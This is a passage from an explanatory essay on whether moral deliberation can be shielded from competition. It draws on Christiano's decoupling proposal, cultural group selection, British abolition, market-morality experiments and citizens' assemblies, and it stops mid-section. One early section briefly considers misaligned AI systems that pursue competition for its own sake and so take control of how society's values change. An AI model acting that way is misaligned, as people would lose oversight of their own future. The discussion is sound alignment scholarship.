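# Can Deliberation Be Separated from Competition in Shaping Long-Run Moral and Social Change?

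## What does it mean to separate deliberation from competition?

Moral views and social institutions can change through deliberation, when people change their minds after thinking a question over, learning something new, or talking with someone who disagrees. They can also change through competition, when one group, idea or institution defeats another and its values spread along with its money, army or audience. Suppose a town gives up its traditional day of rest. The townspeople may have discussed the matter and decided that they would rather each choose their own day off. Or the shops that stayed open all week may have driven the others out of business, leaving only shopkeepers who had never cared for the custom. The custom disappears either way, but only in the first case did the townspeople decide to give it up.

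In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want), published an essay proposing that humanity try to "decouple" these two processes, which he called deliberation and competition. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years on the forum LessWrong about philosophical problems that AI raises, replied in the comments that competition may be what has kept human deliberation sound. Their exchange is the main text of the debate.

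Christiano explained both terms with lists of activities. Deliberation covers thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with and learning from each other, resolving disagreements, and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, advertising, and fighting wars. The activities are sorted more by purpose than by appearance, so a speech or a conversation could belong to either list.

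Christiano was concerned with the kind of people each process produces. Competitive pressure gives people reason to become whoever can win a fight, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best, whether or not they are true. People who deliberate can become who they want to be, wait to hand a decision to an AI until they trust its judgment more than their own, and hold views they really believe. He thought competition would probably speed up and grow more complex over the following hundred years, as AI systems began to replace people and compete on their behalf, and he feared that this would derail deliberation.

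He wanted people to have the time and safety to change however they decide to, individually and together. He was not trying to preserve their current values. The proposal therefore conflicts with two other possible futures. One is value drift, meaning change in values that nobody chose and that those affected might not endorse on reflection. The other is lock-in, where someone fixes values or institutions so firmly that later people cannot change them.

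### Pausing, decoupling and putting it off

In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob compete with each other and disagree about what they want. They could pause, which means agreeing to stop competing while they work out their disagreements. Pausing is demanding because they would have to halt both fighting and any economic development that could put one of them ahead later. If Alice builds a railway during the truce, she will be stronger when it ends. Many pauses would also shift the balance of power themselves. A halt to AI development, for example, would most hurt whoever has the best AI. Christiano did not dismiss pausing, but he thought it uncertain and distant enough that people would want a stopgap.

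Christiano offers decoupling as a stopgap. Alice and Bob go on competing but deliberate independently, so that the struggle does not affect what they conclude. He treats pausing as the special case in which deliberation finishes before competition starts, so the contest comes too late to change the conclusions. This is a little too neat, because Alice and Bob can guess who would win, and the guess may shape what each is willing to agree to. Real people would also enter a pause with the advantages and disadvantages left by earlier contests. Similar difficulties face the long reflection, a proposed long and secure period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

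Without AI, Alice and Bob can achieve a limited version of decoupling by reversing the order. They compete now and plan to deliberate later, or they leave the deliberation to their descendants. Many people similarly make a fortune first and plan to decide afterwards what it is for. Christiano calls this separation incomplete because Alice and Bob will be different people after many years of competition. Someone who has spent two decades treating every conversation as a negotiation may find it hard to have any other kind. Leaving deliberation to descendants doesn't obviously help, because the competition shapes the households they grow up in, and its outcome influences which families still have anything to decide about.

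One way to check whether such an arrangement has worked is to ask whether Alice and Bob would have reached the same conclusions about what to value if Bob had won the competition instead of Alice. Decoupling succeeds to the extent that they would have.

Applied literally, though, the test is too strict, because people also learn from contests. If Bob's harvests fail year after year while Alice's do well, his losses are evidence that he misunderstands farming, and he would be deliberating badly if he ignored them. Christiano counted learning about the world as part of deliberation. So the sensible reading is probably that Bob may learn from the contest, but Alice's greater strength should not by itself settle a moral question between them.

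### Intent alignment as a step

Christiano is best known for his work on intent alignment, which the 2021 essay presents as one step towards decoupling, not as the final goal. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI can make factual, moral and psychological mistakes. Getting an AI to try to do the right thing is therefore a separate problem from working out what is right.

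A complete solution to intent alignment would therefore not resolve Alice and Bob's disagreement. But it might let them stop fighting in person and think while AI systems make money and provide security for them. Misaligned AI could have the opposite effect. If the best way to compete is to build systems that themselves aim to compete, people may lose control over how their society's values change, and the future would follow whatever goals the most competent systems typically pursue. Christiano thought that what we do, given our uncertainty and disagreements, should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI.

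Delegation of this kind helps only if the AI systems gain flexible influence for Alice and Bob, meaning resources or power that they can decide later how to use. Money is much more flexible than a half-built cathedral. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the premise that delegation depends on. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying. In its general form, the assumption is that no group has to fall behind because of its values, since it can copy whatever works for its rivals and use the influence it gains for its own ends.

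In the comments, Wei Dai thought "assumption" was a misleading word because the practical proposal is to work on making the claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for use in arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. Wei Dai also pointed out that people, himself included, confused the claim about influence with a stronger one, that capturing the influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim doesn't follow, because Alice could match every gain her rivals make and then waste all of it on a project she would have rejected if she had thought about it more.

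### Two kinds of independence

Deliberation and competition can be independent in two senses, and Christiano's idealised version of decoupling includes both. The first, which might be called independence of conclusions, is that who wins does not affect what people conclude. The second, independence of resources, is that how people deliberate does not affect what resources they end up with.

People's conclusions can be independent of who wins a competition even when the way they reason affects who wins. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 acres and a year to decide what land is for. They don't talk to each other, and neither pays attention to how the other is doing. Alice decides everything, including how to grow crops, by careful reasoning, while Bob relies on omens. As a result, Bob has to sell Alice 40 acres by the end of the year. Alice concludes that land should be forest, and Bob concludes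 that it should hold monuments to the omens. Each would have reached the same conclusion with more or less land, so their conclusions don't depend on who won. But the way they reasoned changed how much land each of them has, so forest gets 140 acres and monuments get 60.

Now suppose instead that a court permanently fixes both holdings at 100 acres, and a footrace decides whether Alice or Bob will run the village newspaper. Running speed has nothing to do with quality of thought, so this time their resources don't depend on how they deliberate. But the loser reads the paper every morning and by December has come round to the winner's view, so the conclusion they reach depends entirely on who won the race. The village ends up with 200 acres of forest if Alice wins and 200 acres of monuments if Bob does.

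The hope behind decoupling is mostly for independence of conclusions, while much of the doubt concerns independence of resources. If Bob's acres are safe however badly he reasons, he is no longer subject to competitive discipline, the correction of errors that comes from losing ground to rivals who make fewer of them. Christiano found the loss of that check scary, though on balance he still favoured decoupling. Replacing the check requires some other way to tell good reasoning about values from bad. This is a question for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when someone is doing it well.

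The farming example also shows that "conclusions" is ambiguous. Competition did not change Alice's or Bob's mind, yet the share of land that went to forest rose from half to 70 per cent. This is not a problem if the aim is for each person to think freely. But if the aim is for humanity's overall use of its resources to reflect deliberation, the sale of those 40 acres matters a good deal, and more so if the sales continue for centuries. Christiano wrote about humanity's collective choices as well as individual ones, so it seems fair to hold his proposal to the second, more demanding aim.

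### Three routes from competition to values

What happened to Bob's land is an example of selection among values, in which some values spread because their holders gain more resources, survivors or successors. The town whose shopkeepers kept no day of rest changed in the same way, without anyone being persuaded. Over long periods, a slight advantage is enough for this to happen. If two groups start with equal resources and one group's resources grow 1 per cent a year faster, that group will have about 145 times as much as the other after 500 years. Selection most favours the holders of power-maximising values, who prize growth and control for their own sake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls them "locusts". If the strategy-stealing assumption held, they would lose their advantage, because everyone else could grow just as fast while keeping their own ends.

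Persuasion influences what people believe. A toy company that outspends its rivals on advertising may convince parents that a loving family buys its toys, and it will succeed more because of its budget than because the message is true. Alice and Bob can't protect themselves simply by refusing to listen, since hearing other people's arguments is a large part of deliberation. Christiano therefore thought persuasion did not fit cleanly under either of his two headings, and he did not expect to separate it fully from competition.

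Bargaining power can determine what people agree to without changing their private beliefs. When flatmates draw up house rules and one of them owns the flat, the rules on noise and guests will probably suit the owner, however politely everyone talks. Christiano regarded negotiation and compromise as an important part of deliberation, so he could not avoid this problem by ruling bargaining out. The political scientist Ian Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argued that the same problem arises in institutions meant to encourage political deliberation, where people with intense preferences and abundant resources can use their leverage to bargain for the outcomes they prefer. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of Christiano's. He argued that a healthy democracy depends on competition between political programmes, and that adding more deliberation undermines it.

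## Has competition improved or corrupted morality in the past?

Shapiro was defending competition between political parties, but the idea that competition has made people more moral is much older. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, supposed that a tribe whose members were "always ready to aid one another" would defeat most other tribes, so that sympathy and courage would spread. If he was right, people hold some of their values today because earlier groups with those values defeated their rivals. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect values from competition, since competition may still be improving them.

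### How competition between groups can spread norms

Darwin's idea survives in the theory of cultural group selection, which holds that groups pass on their norms by teaching and imitation, and that competition between groups makes some norms more common than others. Its best-known proponents are Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) sets out the case for the theory. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2020) reviews the wider field.

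The process begins with groups that have different norms. For example, people in one valley expect every household to help repair the irrigation channels, while people in the next leave the job to volunteers. People move and marry between valleys, so the difference would soon disappear if newcomers kept their old habits. Richerson and colleagues list several reasons why the difference can last. People tend to copy what most of their neighbours do. Some customs also benefit people only when others share them. If a village holds its market on Tuesdays, a trader gains nothing by turning up on Friday. Neighbours also punish people who break the rules, which can keep almost any norm in place, including a useless or cruel one.

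The valleys then compete. The one with good channels may feed more children and found new villages, or win a war and absorb the losers. Its neighbours may copy its rules after seeing the harvest, or families from the dry valley may move there.

Cooperators can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. Suppose there are two villages of 100 people. The first has 80 cooperators and 20 free riders, and the second has 20 cooperators and 80 free riders. In the first village, each cooperator leaves 2 successors (children or imitators) and each free rider leaves 2.25. In the second, where people get less help, the figures are 1 and 1.25. The cooperators' share falls from 80 to 78 per cent in the first village and from 20 to 17 per cent in the second. But the first village has grown much faster, so cooperators now make up 180 of the 325 people,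 or 55 per cent, up from half. This can't continue indefinitely if free riders keep gaining inside each village, so the theory relies heavily on conformity and punishment to hold them back.

Change of this kind can be very slow. Richerson and colleagues report an estimate, based on how often groups in Papua New Guinea died out or merged into others, that a norm good for the group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region. Imitation can work faster, and it also involves more thought. A family that leaves a feuding valley for a peaceful one has compared two ways of living and chosen one, which is close to deliberation. But a church can also grow through higher birth rates, without winning a theological argument. Richerson and colleagues cite research on American Protestant churches in the twentieth century, in which differences in birth rates did more than conversions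 to determine which churches grew.

Norms that help a group win may also harm outsiders. The Turkana, a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya, raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. An average raid involves 315 men, most of them not close relatives, and the men's peers punish cowardice. According to Richerson and colleagues, raids between ethnic groups account for half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana accounts for 1 per cent. Asked about imaginary raids, Turkana raiders approved of taking animals from another ethnic group but strongly disapproved of taking them from another Turkana territory, although their own territory would have gained from both. These norms keep the Turkana largely at peace with one another and also help them raid their neighbours.

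*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) tests a related prediction, that if whole cultures have been competing, people should cooperate more readily with groups whose norms resemble their own. The study found this pattern among 759 people from the Turkana and three other Kenyan herding peoples. This fits the theory, but people might also prefer culturally similar partners simply because they find them easier to understand and trust.

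The epidemiologist Daniel Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts the rest of the mechanism. On his reading of the evidence, people evaluate local norms rather than simply absorbing them and punishing anyone who breaks them, and they redesign norms to suit themselves where they can. Since a person's prospects often depend on the group's, especially in a conflict, self-interested people will often design rules that benefit the group. The households in the irrigation valley would then have made their rule because they worked out that they needed water. If Smith is right, more of our morality came from reasoning and bargaining, and less from victory over other groups, than the theory suggests. The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outside because both predict successful, cooperative groups.

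### The abolition of the British slave trade and slavery

The British campaign against slavery is harder to explain by group advantage, since the campaigners were trying to protect people their own country was exploiting. In the 1780s British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than those of any other nation. Competition had encouraged the slave trade. Britain and France had fought repeatedly over sugar islands, and a Liverpool merchant who quit on principle could expect his rivals to take his share. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire.

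The historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the Caribbean colonies had been in decline since the American Revolution disrupted their supplies, and that British industrialists no longer wanted to support the planters' protected sugar market. In his view, abolitionists could succeed once slavery had stopped being useful to powerful people. If he was right, the moral change mostly followed a shift in economic power.

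Seymour Drescher argued nearly the reverse in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. He used trade figures to show that the slave colonies were at least as important to British commerce just before 1807 as before the American war. The revolution in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) had ruined British planters' biggest competitor, and Britain had recently conquered fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana that planters wanted enslaved people to clear. The slave trade thus still had room to grow when Parliament stopped it, and planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying captives.

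Drescher's argument about 1807 is more convincing, though economics may still help explain the timing. David Beck Ryden, in *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009), points to a glut of sugar and low prices in the years before the ban, which weakened the planters' case for more labour. The economic explanation is stronger for 1833, when many of the older colonies were in trouble, but Drescher could reply that the ban had caused part of that trouble. Nor does the economic explanation show, for either date, why so many people with no stake in sugar signed petitions.

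Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) asks why British abolitionists began campaigning when they did. British writers had condemned slavery for decades without organising against it. The quarrel with the American colonies then made slavery useful as a political accusation. Colonists complained that Parliament was enslaving them, British critics pointed out that many colonists owned slaves, and Americans answered that British merchants had sold them those slaves. Each side had a reason to look less guilty than the other. After Britain lost the war, abolition offered a way to restore the country's moral reputation. Some Evangelicals also hoped that leading a popular humanitarian cause would win respect for their wider religious reforms. Brown accepts that the campaigners meant what they said, but he thinks that sincere dislike of slavery was common and easy to hold, and that it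 took particular circumstances to make people act on it.

Argument still contributed a great deal to the abolition of the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, a campaigner, travelled from port to port interviewing sailors and copying ships' records. He found that British seamen on slave ships died at a terrible rate, which undermined the claim that the trade trained men for the navy. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his enslavement in 1789. In Manchester, more than 10,000 people, about a fifth of the town, signed an early petition against the trade, although they had some economic reason not to because the town sold cotton goods to slave traders.

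Public opinion alone did not end Britain's slave trade. The abolitionists succeeded after they also appealed to national rivalry. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords let the matter drop. War with revolutionary France then made popular reform look dangerous. In 1806, after moral appeals had failed to persuade Parliament for fifteen years, the abolitionists tried an approach devised by the lawyer James Stephen. They presented a ban on supplying captives to foreign and enemy colonies as a way to hurt Britain's rivals. It passed, cutting off a large part of the trade, and the full ban followed in 1807 by 283 votes to 16 in the Commons.

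Emancipation needed more pressure. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted in 1831 and 1832, and many in London concluded that slavery could not continue peacefully. The Reform Act of 1832 then removed parliamentary seats that the planters' allies had relied on. The owners still had enough bargaining power to obtain £20 million in compensation, roughly 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. They also obtained several more years of compulsory labour, called apprenticeship, from the people they had enslaved, who received no money.

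Outside the empire, Britain used its navy to suppress the slave trade. Over about sixty years its patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed around 150,000 people. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the whole campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil soon began to enforce a ban it had long ignored. Traders still carried roughly three million captives across the Atlantic after 1807.

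If France had won the naval war, the Atlantic slave trade might have lasted much longer, since Napoleon had restored slavery in French colonies in 1802. People in Manchester could still have thought the trade wrong, for most of the same reasons. So, on the question from Alice and Bob's case, the British public's private conclusions seem fairly independent of who won, although the outcome seems to have mattered a great deal for millions of other people. Even the claim about the British public needs qualifying, because on Brown's account Britain's defeat in America helped turn private opinion into a campaign.

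### Rivalry between states and the freedom to disagree

The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a broader claim for competition in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Early modern Europe had many governments but one community of scholars, the Republic of Letters, who exchanged books and letters across borders. Rulers wanted talented people for their usefulness and prestige, and a ruler who silenced a thinker might lose him to a rival. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo, a publisher in Leiden printed his last great book. Descartes did much of his work in the Dutch Republic, and Locke took refuge there. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), traces this political division to the failure of any empire after Rome to reunite Europe, while Chinese dynasties repeatedly restored a single state. Wei Dai drew on the Enlightenment similarly in his reply to Christiano.

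Rivalry between states can't have been enough to produce the Enlightenment, because Europe was divided for about a thousand years before it, and other politically divided regions never had one. Mokyr argues that Europe also needed its shared scholarly world, since a heretic gains little from crossing a border if nobody on the other side can read him. The same rivalry contributed to long wars and to the slave colonies.

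The thesis also gives more support to the value of independent jurisdictions than to the value of military rivalry between them. A Dutch press beyond the Inquisition's reach protected Galileo's book, and the Dutch did not have to defeat the Papal States to provide that protection. A world with many independent jurisdictions and a right to leave them might give dissidents the same protection with much less fighting. Scheidel would probably object that without military rivalry the jurisdictions would not have stayed independent or had much reason to welcome foreigners.

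### Experiments on markets and moral behaviour

Historians cannot observe how the eighteenth century would have gone without its wars, but experimenters can vary competition on a much smaller scale while holding other things fixed.

In the best-known experiment, Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers kept alive the ones that participants saved. Of 124 people who made a single private choice, 46 per cent let the mouse die for €10. Others were paired as buyer and seller in a market and bargained over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. In this market, 26 of 36 sellers (72 per cent) accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 per cent. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower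 moral values.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the private choosers had decided once, while the traders had played ten rounds. A trader who held out nine times and gave in once counted as willing to kill the mouse. They ran a new experiment in Zurich with 666 participants, separately varying whether people traded in a market and how many times they decided. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the percentage who accepted 10 francs or less at least once.

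| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Private choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but most of it comes from the number of rounds, and the small gaps between the rows are not statistically significant. Behaviour was stable on average from round to round, but many participants wavered, so ten rounds gave them more chances to lapse than one. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price, so that a single lapse counted less, the ten-round figures fell to 57.1 per cent for private choice and 56.6 per cent for the market. Those figures are still higher than in a single round, so repetition seems to have had some real effect.

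Their result removes the main evidence for the claim about mice, but, as they say, it does not show that markets are harmless. Bargaining with one other person over 20 francs is also rather mild competition, since neither person has a rival to undercut or a business to lose.

Because each laboratory tests competition in its own way, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked teams of researchers to design online experiments on the same question, how competition affects moral behavior. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants, about 400 per design. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the competitive version paid a bonus for reporting more than a rival, so cheating could help them win. In another, participants did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25 players, and then decided how much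 of 50 pence to give to charity.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The effect was about −0.085 in Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. An average person in the competitive condition therefore behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the control group. In the main analysis, competition significantly worsened behaviour in eight designs and improved it in two, at the 5 per cent threshold. The remaining designs showed no clear effect.

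The choice of design mattered more than the average effect. Huber and colleagues estimated that a randomly chosen design could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31, so a single experiment could lead someone to conclude that competition does noticeable harm or noticeable good. When analyzed alone, the half of the designs that the teams had rated higher for quality showed no clear negative effect. Participants also competed online against strangers for small sums. The study is good evidence that a brief contest does not usually turn people into cheats, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a long career in a ruthless industry.

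### Competition inside groups and between them

A sales office that pays a bonus only to its best performer gives colleagues a reason to hide leads from one another. If the office will close unless it outsells a rival firm, they have a reason to share them. An average across all kinds of competition can obscure this difference between competition within groups and competition between them, and most of Huber and colleagues' designs had individuals compete against one another.

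Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) found in *The origins of human prosociality* that trust rose where competition between firms increased, and that people who moved to more competitive industries also became more trusting. They compared the different years in which American states deregulated their banks with the opening and closing of firms, and with survey answers about whether most people can be trusted. The findings fit cultural group selection, since firms whose staff cooperate should survive more often and other firms may copy them. However, deregulation also changes other things, including who can borrow and which jobs exist.

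They also ran a laboratory game in which members of a group could keep their money or pay into a shared pool. In the competitive version, a group got its share of the pool only if it contributed at least as much as another group chosen at random. People contributed more in this version, and kept doing so through all the rounds. Afterwards they reported more trust in people generally.

Self-interest can explain the higher contributions, because a player who holds back may now lose the payment for the whole group, including themselves. *Why humans might help strangers* makes the general point that stronger competition between groups brings individual and group interests closer together. The game tested how people respond to group rivalry but not the slow selection of norms, since no group died out, grew or was imitated. The rise in general trust is more interesting, because players earned nothing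 by trusting people outside the game. It also suggests that rivalry between groups doesn't always make people suspicious of outsiders, although the Turkana raids might lead one to expect that it would.

Teamwork inside a firm can still serve a harmful business. McRorie's *Markets and Moral Formation* (2026) reviews research on when competition rewards sellers for ethical conduct. Customers have to care about the conduct, be able to observe it, and have somewhere else to shop. Livestock farming often doesn't meet these conditions. Buyers seldom see how a farm treats its animals, and a farmer with thin profit margins can't easily afford gentler methods. A well-run farm whose workers trust each other completely would face the same pressure. McRorie cites the economist Steven McMullen's observation that producers have come to defend the harsher methods in moral terms. If the defence is sincere,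 competition has changed what these farmers believe as well as what they do, the kind of influence Christiano wanted to prevent.

McRorie also describes experiments in which people played a game under two names, with identical choices each time. People cooperated less when researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" rather than the "Community Game". The participants evidently brought their ideas about business and community to the game.

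The same goes for every control group in these studies. Their members had no prize to compete for during a half-hour experiment, but they had grown up among competing schools, employers and states. The abolitionists also argued in a country where newspapers competed for sales and parties competed for office. None of this evidence comes from a society that deliberated apart from competition, so we cannot use it to determine whether such a society would have condemned slavery sooner or never condemned it at all.

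## Can groups today discuss values without competitive pressure?

Small groups have tried to deliberate apart from competition, if only for a weekend or a summer. Some were writing constitutions, and others were citizens whom a government or university had invited to discuss abortion or immigration. The organisers couldn't undo the effects of earlier competition, but they could decide who took part, who watched, and what anyone could gain by winning an argument.

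### Arguing and bargaining

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the best-known account of what such a group should aim for. He distinguished communicative action, in which people cooperate because they agree that a goal is worth pursuing, from strategic action, in which each person tries to influence the others through what they want or fear. If Alice convinces Bob that the hillside needs trees to hold the soil, and he helps her plant them, they have acted communicatively. If he helps her plant the same trees because she threatens to block his road, she has acted strategically.

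In Habermas's ideal discussion, nobody with something relevant to say is excluded, and everyone has an equal voice. People say what they honestly think, and only the arguments put pressure on them. He first called this the "ideal speech situation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he later dropped the phrase because it suggested a condition that real discussions had to measure up to. He came to think of these conditions as things people must presuppose when they argue seriously, even when the conditions aren't met. For example, a manager who asks her staff for honest criticism has to talk as though her power to sack them didn't matter, even though everyone knows it does.

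The political theorist Jon Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 essay, similarly distinguished arguing from bargaining. Arguing means claiming that a statement is true or right, while bargaining means making threats and promises that the other side must find credible. Most negotiations contain both. A union and an employer bargain over pay, but they argue over the firm's finances and the likely rate of inflation, because they can't set future inflation by agreement.

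Bargaining and arguing are also easy to confuse, because people who are bargaining often have reason to sound as if they are arguing. A union leader may present a threat as a warning, saying with regret that her members will be too demoralised to work without a pay rise. A landowner may appeal to a principle because it favours landowners. So we can't conclude from a transcript full of reasons that those reasons decided the outcome.

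### Philadelphia and Paris

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), Elster compared the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in front of spectators.

The American delegates chose secrecy partly to guard against their own vanity. James Madison later explained that members would have felt obliged to stick to opinions they had stated in public, whereas in private they could give up an opinion once they no longer believed it. But secrecy also gives people less need to pretend that a proposal is good for everyone. Elster found both effects in Madison's notes, which contain some very good rational discussion and some very hard bargains. Some states threatened to leave the Union if they could not keep slavery. The threat worked, and enslaved people, who had the most to lose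 from the bargain, had no delegates.

In Paris the speakers always appealed to the public interest, but Elster writes that many were speaking and voting against their convictions. Radical members insisted on roll-call votes, which let spectators see who had opposed them and circulate lists of names in the city. Fear of those lists did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and for an absolute royal veto. Someone who read only the debates could easily think that argument had decided the result.

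Elster nevertheless thought that an audience could do good, through what he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who wants lower taxes for himself has to defend them in public as a benefit to the nation. When the same principle later works against him, he can't drop it without looking like an opportunist. If he repeats it long enough, he may come to believe it.

The evidence for this is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity describes research by Daniel Naurin on industry lobbyists in the European Union and by Nina Eliasoph on activists. Both found that people appealed to self-interest more in public than in private, the reverse of what Elster's idea predicts. The entry also cites a study of central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that experts concerned about their careers are less willing to voice dissent when the public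 can read what they said.

Comparing two assemblies can't show how much of the difference came from secrecy, since there was a revolution going on outside the one in Paris. But the comparison does suggest that organisers should decide separately whether to make talking and voting secret. The political scientist John Ferejohn points out in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* that a body can do either. The French delegates had the worst combination for honest voting, because a crowd watched from the gallery and votes were recorded by name. They did remove another pressure by accepting Robespierre's proposal to bar themselves from the next legislature, so that none of them would be designing a job for himself.

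### How a citizens' assembly reduces the pressure

Organisers of modern citizens' assemblies try to remove several of these pressures. They choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. Members have no donors to repay, no party to obey and no re-election to seek. Ambition and a talent for campaigning also affect who takes part less than they do in elections, although people can refuse the invitation and those who accept may be unusually interested. Experts on different sides give evidence, facilitators make sure that quiet members get a turn, and members vote in private.

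Ireland used this method to discuss abortion. In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which recognised a right to life of the unborn equal to that of the mother (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The amendment prevented abortion in nearly all cases. Politicians who reopened the question risked losing their seats. In 2016 parliament referred it to an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company chose the citizens to reflect the country's mix of age, sex, region and social class.

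The members met on five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and talked in small groups with facilitators. The public could watch the main sessions online but not the small-group discussions. On the last weekend, the members agreed the issues and the wording of the ballot papers before they voted. The Citizens' Assembly's *Transcript of Final Weekend* (2017) contains long exchanges about that wording.

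They then voted in secret. According to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time*, 91 members took part in the first day's ballots and rejected the existing provision by almost seven to one. They preferred replacing it to deleting it by only 12 percentage points. The Journal reported that 57 per cent wanted the constitution to leave abortion law to parliament. The next day 64 per cent voted to make abortion lawful for any reason, though nearly all of them wanted to limit how late in pregnancy it could take place.

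In a national referendum in May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters approved a change much like the one the assembly had recommended. If the organisers had steered the members to an eccentric conclusion, the gap between the assembly and the country would probably have been bigger.

It is harder to know whether the assembly changed voters' minds. In February 2016, before it first met, a poll commissioned by Amnesty International (2017), which campaigned for repeal, found that 80 per cent would vote to repeal the amendment, either outright or with reasonable restrictions on abortion. The assembly may have done more to reassure politicians that change was safe than to persuade voters that it was right. That would still be useful, because it would suggest that electoral competition had kept politicians from reopening the question after many people had made up their minds.

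### America in One Room

A deliberative poll makes changes of opinion easier to measure, because the organisers question participants before and after the discussion. The participants also do not have to reach a joint verdict, so none of them has to win over the rest.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up a large deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. An advisory committee whose members held differing views had checked the briefing papers. Participants talked in groups of about 13, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other, and gave their views in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people answered essentially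 the same questions without attending.

The organisers had picked 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarised. On 20 of them the parties ended the weekend significantly closer together, while the control group hardly moved. Before the discussion, 79 per cent of Republicans thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the country legally. Afterwards 40 per cent did. Democrats' support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent after people brought up the national debt. Each party's supporters also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly.

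Talking seems to have changed people's opinions in a way that reading alone did not. When organisers of earlier deliberative polls separated the two, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Ten months later, most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared, and there appeared to be no lasting effect compared with the control group. The participants had gone home to an unusually bitter election campaign. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a public consultation needs people's considered views at the time of the decision, and that opinions can be expected to revert afterwards.

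Other differences did last. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a civic awakening, and they checked that the two groups were still similar in age, education and party. Still, a gap that large a year after one weekend is surprising enough that the study needs repeating, particularly since the changes in opinion that might have explained it had faded. People who agree to fly to Dallas to discuss politics may also differ from other voters in ways the researchers did not measure.

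The fading matters for Christiano's proposal because pausing competition assumes that people can finish deliberating and then compete without losing what they concluded. The participants may have reached their real views in Dallas before the campaign drew them away again. Or the pleasant company may have influenced the views they expressed in Dallas, and they had reconsidered by July. The surveys can't show which opinion they would endorse if they compared the two.

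### Discussion among people who agree

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that discussion can go wrong even without competition. They brought together about 60 people in Colorado, half from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs, after screening out people whose politics didn't match their city's reputation. Small groups from each city discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement, with no office or prize at stake.

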